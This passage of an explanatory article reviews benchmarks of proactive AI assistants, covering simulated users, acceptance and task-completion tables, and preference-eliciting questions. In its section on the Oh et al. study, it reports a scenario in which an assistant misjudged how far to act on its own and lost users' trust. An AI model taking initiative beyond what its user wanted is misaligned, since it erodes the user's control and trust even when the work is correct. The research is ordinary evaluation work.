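| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 11.7 |

GPT-5's acceptance rate was only eight points below Claude's, but GPT-5 made three times as many offers that the user did not accept. Someone using their phone would probably notice the number of interruptions more than the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of whether the assistant can do the work. The user accepted most of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen completed fewer than one task in five.

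Some of the offers that the user did not accept may still have been welcome. The user rejected only 6.4 per cent of Gemma's proposals outright. In 74.7 per cent of cases it looked for more information first, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the offer came too early. Across all seven assistants, most of these searches ended only because the simulation reached its ten-turn limit, so a longer test might give different acceptance rates.

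### The same offers, a different user

The simulated user has instructions to be "EXTREMELY STRICT" about accepting proposals, but its strictness depends on the model that plays it. The researchers repeated 50 of the tasks with three models as the user. Each cell shows the share of proposals accepted, then the share of tasks completed.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
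|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% / 45.5% | 49.5% / 26.0% | 80.0% / 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% / 37.0% | 34.7% / 25.0% | 77.0% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% / 35.0% | 32.9% / 26.0% | 74.6% / 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 13.5% | 76.4% / 11.5% |

Claude has the highest acceptance rate with every user, but the order of the other assistants changes from user to user, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that the order stays the same. With Qwen as the user, Gemini's task completion rate was eight percentage points higher than Claude's, so a developer who went by completed tasks would not choose Claude.

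Qwen was also the most permissive user. It accepted between 74.6 and 80.0 per cent of proposals from each of the four assistants, including the one that completed only 11.5 per cent of the tasks. A user who accepted everything would give every assistant a perfect acceptance rate, no matter how often it interrupted. A user who is too strict rejects good offers, which then count as failures because the assistant needs permission to act.

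The researchers checked the tasks by hand but had no people play the user, so it is unclear which of the three simulated users is closest to a real person. They acknowledge that their simulation leaves out fatigue, mood and differences in trust. Some people would accept a proposal without checking it, and others would reject a good one because it came at a bad time.

### Hints released one at a time

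An assistant can also be proactive in an ordinary chat, by acting on something the user mentioned but didn't ask about. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on this using 198 simulated dialogues. In one scenario, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of cash and waste figures. The worker wants to prepare for a meeting with the manager and ask for more responsibility, but the assistant can only infer this from details such as a passing mention of the meeting.

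A planning model decides what the user reveals, with at most one main detail per message. Another model then writes the message in one of 24 communication styles. The dialogues contain 624 points, called triggers, where the planner sets out, before the assistant answers, what a proactive reply would contain. The table shows how often four of the models passed.

| | After one detail | After several details | After the user says the task is done |
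|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

Models did worst once the user had finished. In one dialogue, the user says the paperwork for an art installation is final and they will load the car after work. GPT-5.5 passed by listing the equipment to pack, while Qwen failed because it only praised the plan and wished the user luck.

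The planner controls how quickly the user reveals information, but the user cannot react to the model being tested. Harfi and colleagues generated the dialogues once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Every other model reads the transcript up to a trigger and writes a single reply. This puts all the models in the same situation, but the user can't accept the suggestion, reject it or get annoyed. The choice of Gemini also had some effect on the rankings. When the researchers regenerated 20 dialogues with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the rankings of 11 models on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.80 overall, but 0.59 for replies after the task was done.

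The researchers want the assistant to show initiative at every trigger, and they don't score the turns in between. An assistant that adds a relevant suggestion to every message therefore loses no points, even if the user only wanted to say goodbye.

Harfi and colleagues asked people whether they valued this kind of help. Raters compared ordinary Gemini replies with replies that Gemini wrote after seeing the scoring criteria, all from the point where the user had finished. They preferred the second kind in 80 per cent of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because raters had to choose the "more helpful and proactive" reply, which favours replies that show more initiative. They were also reading other people's conversations, so an unwanted suggestion hardly inconvenienced them. In a separate check, the majority of raters gave the same mark as the automatic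 judge on 29 of 45 replies. Neither study tested whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

### A user who waits to be asked

An assistant that works for the same person for months can also ask about preferences it will need later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. If the assistant doesn't ask, it may accept an invitation to such an event while the user is offline.

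The benchmark has 20 synthetic people with a total of 284 hidden preferences. Each preference has one later task that depends on it. Before these tasks, the assistant helps each person with about 28 everyday errands. The simulated user starts each errand with a short request, leaves the assistant to ask for details, and is instructed not to volunteer anything that isn't directly relevant.

The simulated user has no access to the hidden preferences either. When the assistant asks about a lasting preference, one model detects the question and another checks the hidden list for a match. If there is a match, the program inserts the answer into the user's reply. Otherwise the user says they have no strong preference. The simulated user therefore can't volunteer any of the preferences being tested.

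Without any instruction to ask, the eight models got between 15.0 and 23.7 per cent of the later tasks right. When told the relevant preference, they got between 82.5 and 96.7 per cent right. Part of this gap comes from how Wu and colleagues selected the preferences and tasks. They kept only preferences that go against what an assistant would normally do, such as deleting promotional emails instead of archiving them, and discarded tasks that a model could usually get right without knowing the preference. The gap therefore doesn't show how often an assistant that never asks would displease a real person.

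### What a needless question costs

The researchers also tried letting the models ask about lasting preferences, and requiring them to ask one such question per errand. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.7, with the number of questions calculated from its average per errand.

| | Questions per person | Later tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to ask | about 4 | 28.7% |
| Required to ask | about 29 | 32.1% |

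Required questions gave the better score, but only 8.9 per cent of them matched a hidden preference. Each person has 14.2 later tasks on average, so about 25 extra questions produced roughly half an extra correct task. Wu and colleagues define the value of asking as its benefit in later tasks minus the cost to the user, but their main score leaves out the cost. If a correct task is worth 1 and each question costs c, the extra questions are worthwhile only if

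25c < 0.48

or if a question costs the user less than about a fiftieth of what a correct task is worth. Even the half task may be partly chance, because Opus went through the experiment only once.

The simulated user makes questions look more useful than they would be with many real people. A real person booking a restaurant might ask for "somewhere quiet", and the assistant could learn the preference without asking. The simulated user also stays polite after two dozen pointless questions, when a real person might stop answering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their user leaves out differences in how people answer questions and volunteer or revise preferences, and warn that an assistant trained towards this goal could ask intrusive questions. One of the researchers audited 100 of the preferences and the tasks based on them, but no real users took part.

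### Trust after an unwanted intervention

None of these three designs includes an instruction for the simulated user to trust the assistant less after a bad offer or a pointless question. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a scenario-based study of 30 real people, whose trust fell sharply after the assistant once misjudged how far it should go on its own, even though its work was correct. Better behaviour afterwards did not always restore their trust.

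Language models that judged the assistant's trustworthiness were much less sensitive to such mistakes and mostly gave high ratings when the work was good. A language model playing the user may also underreact to such mistakes, although judging a conversation is a different task from taking part in one.

Timing mattered to the participants as well. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help that the assistant prepared while they were away, even if they had to correct it. A simulated user whose responses depend only on whether an offer matches its goal would not reproduce this pattern.

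Oh and colleagues created Proactivity-Gym, a test in which these effects can build up over seven to ten simulated days. Each of its ten scenarios has three versions of the user, who differ in whether they want the assistant to prepare work, suggest it or carry it out. The user's feedback can change later interactions, much as simulated users of AI companions reveal more only when the companion treats them well. The study with 30 people supports making trust depend on the assistant's past actions. To set how quickly a simulated user should lose patience, researchers would need to observe people who use such an assistant for their own work over several days.
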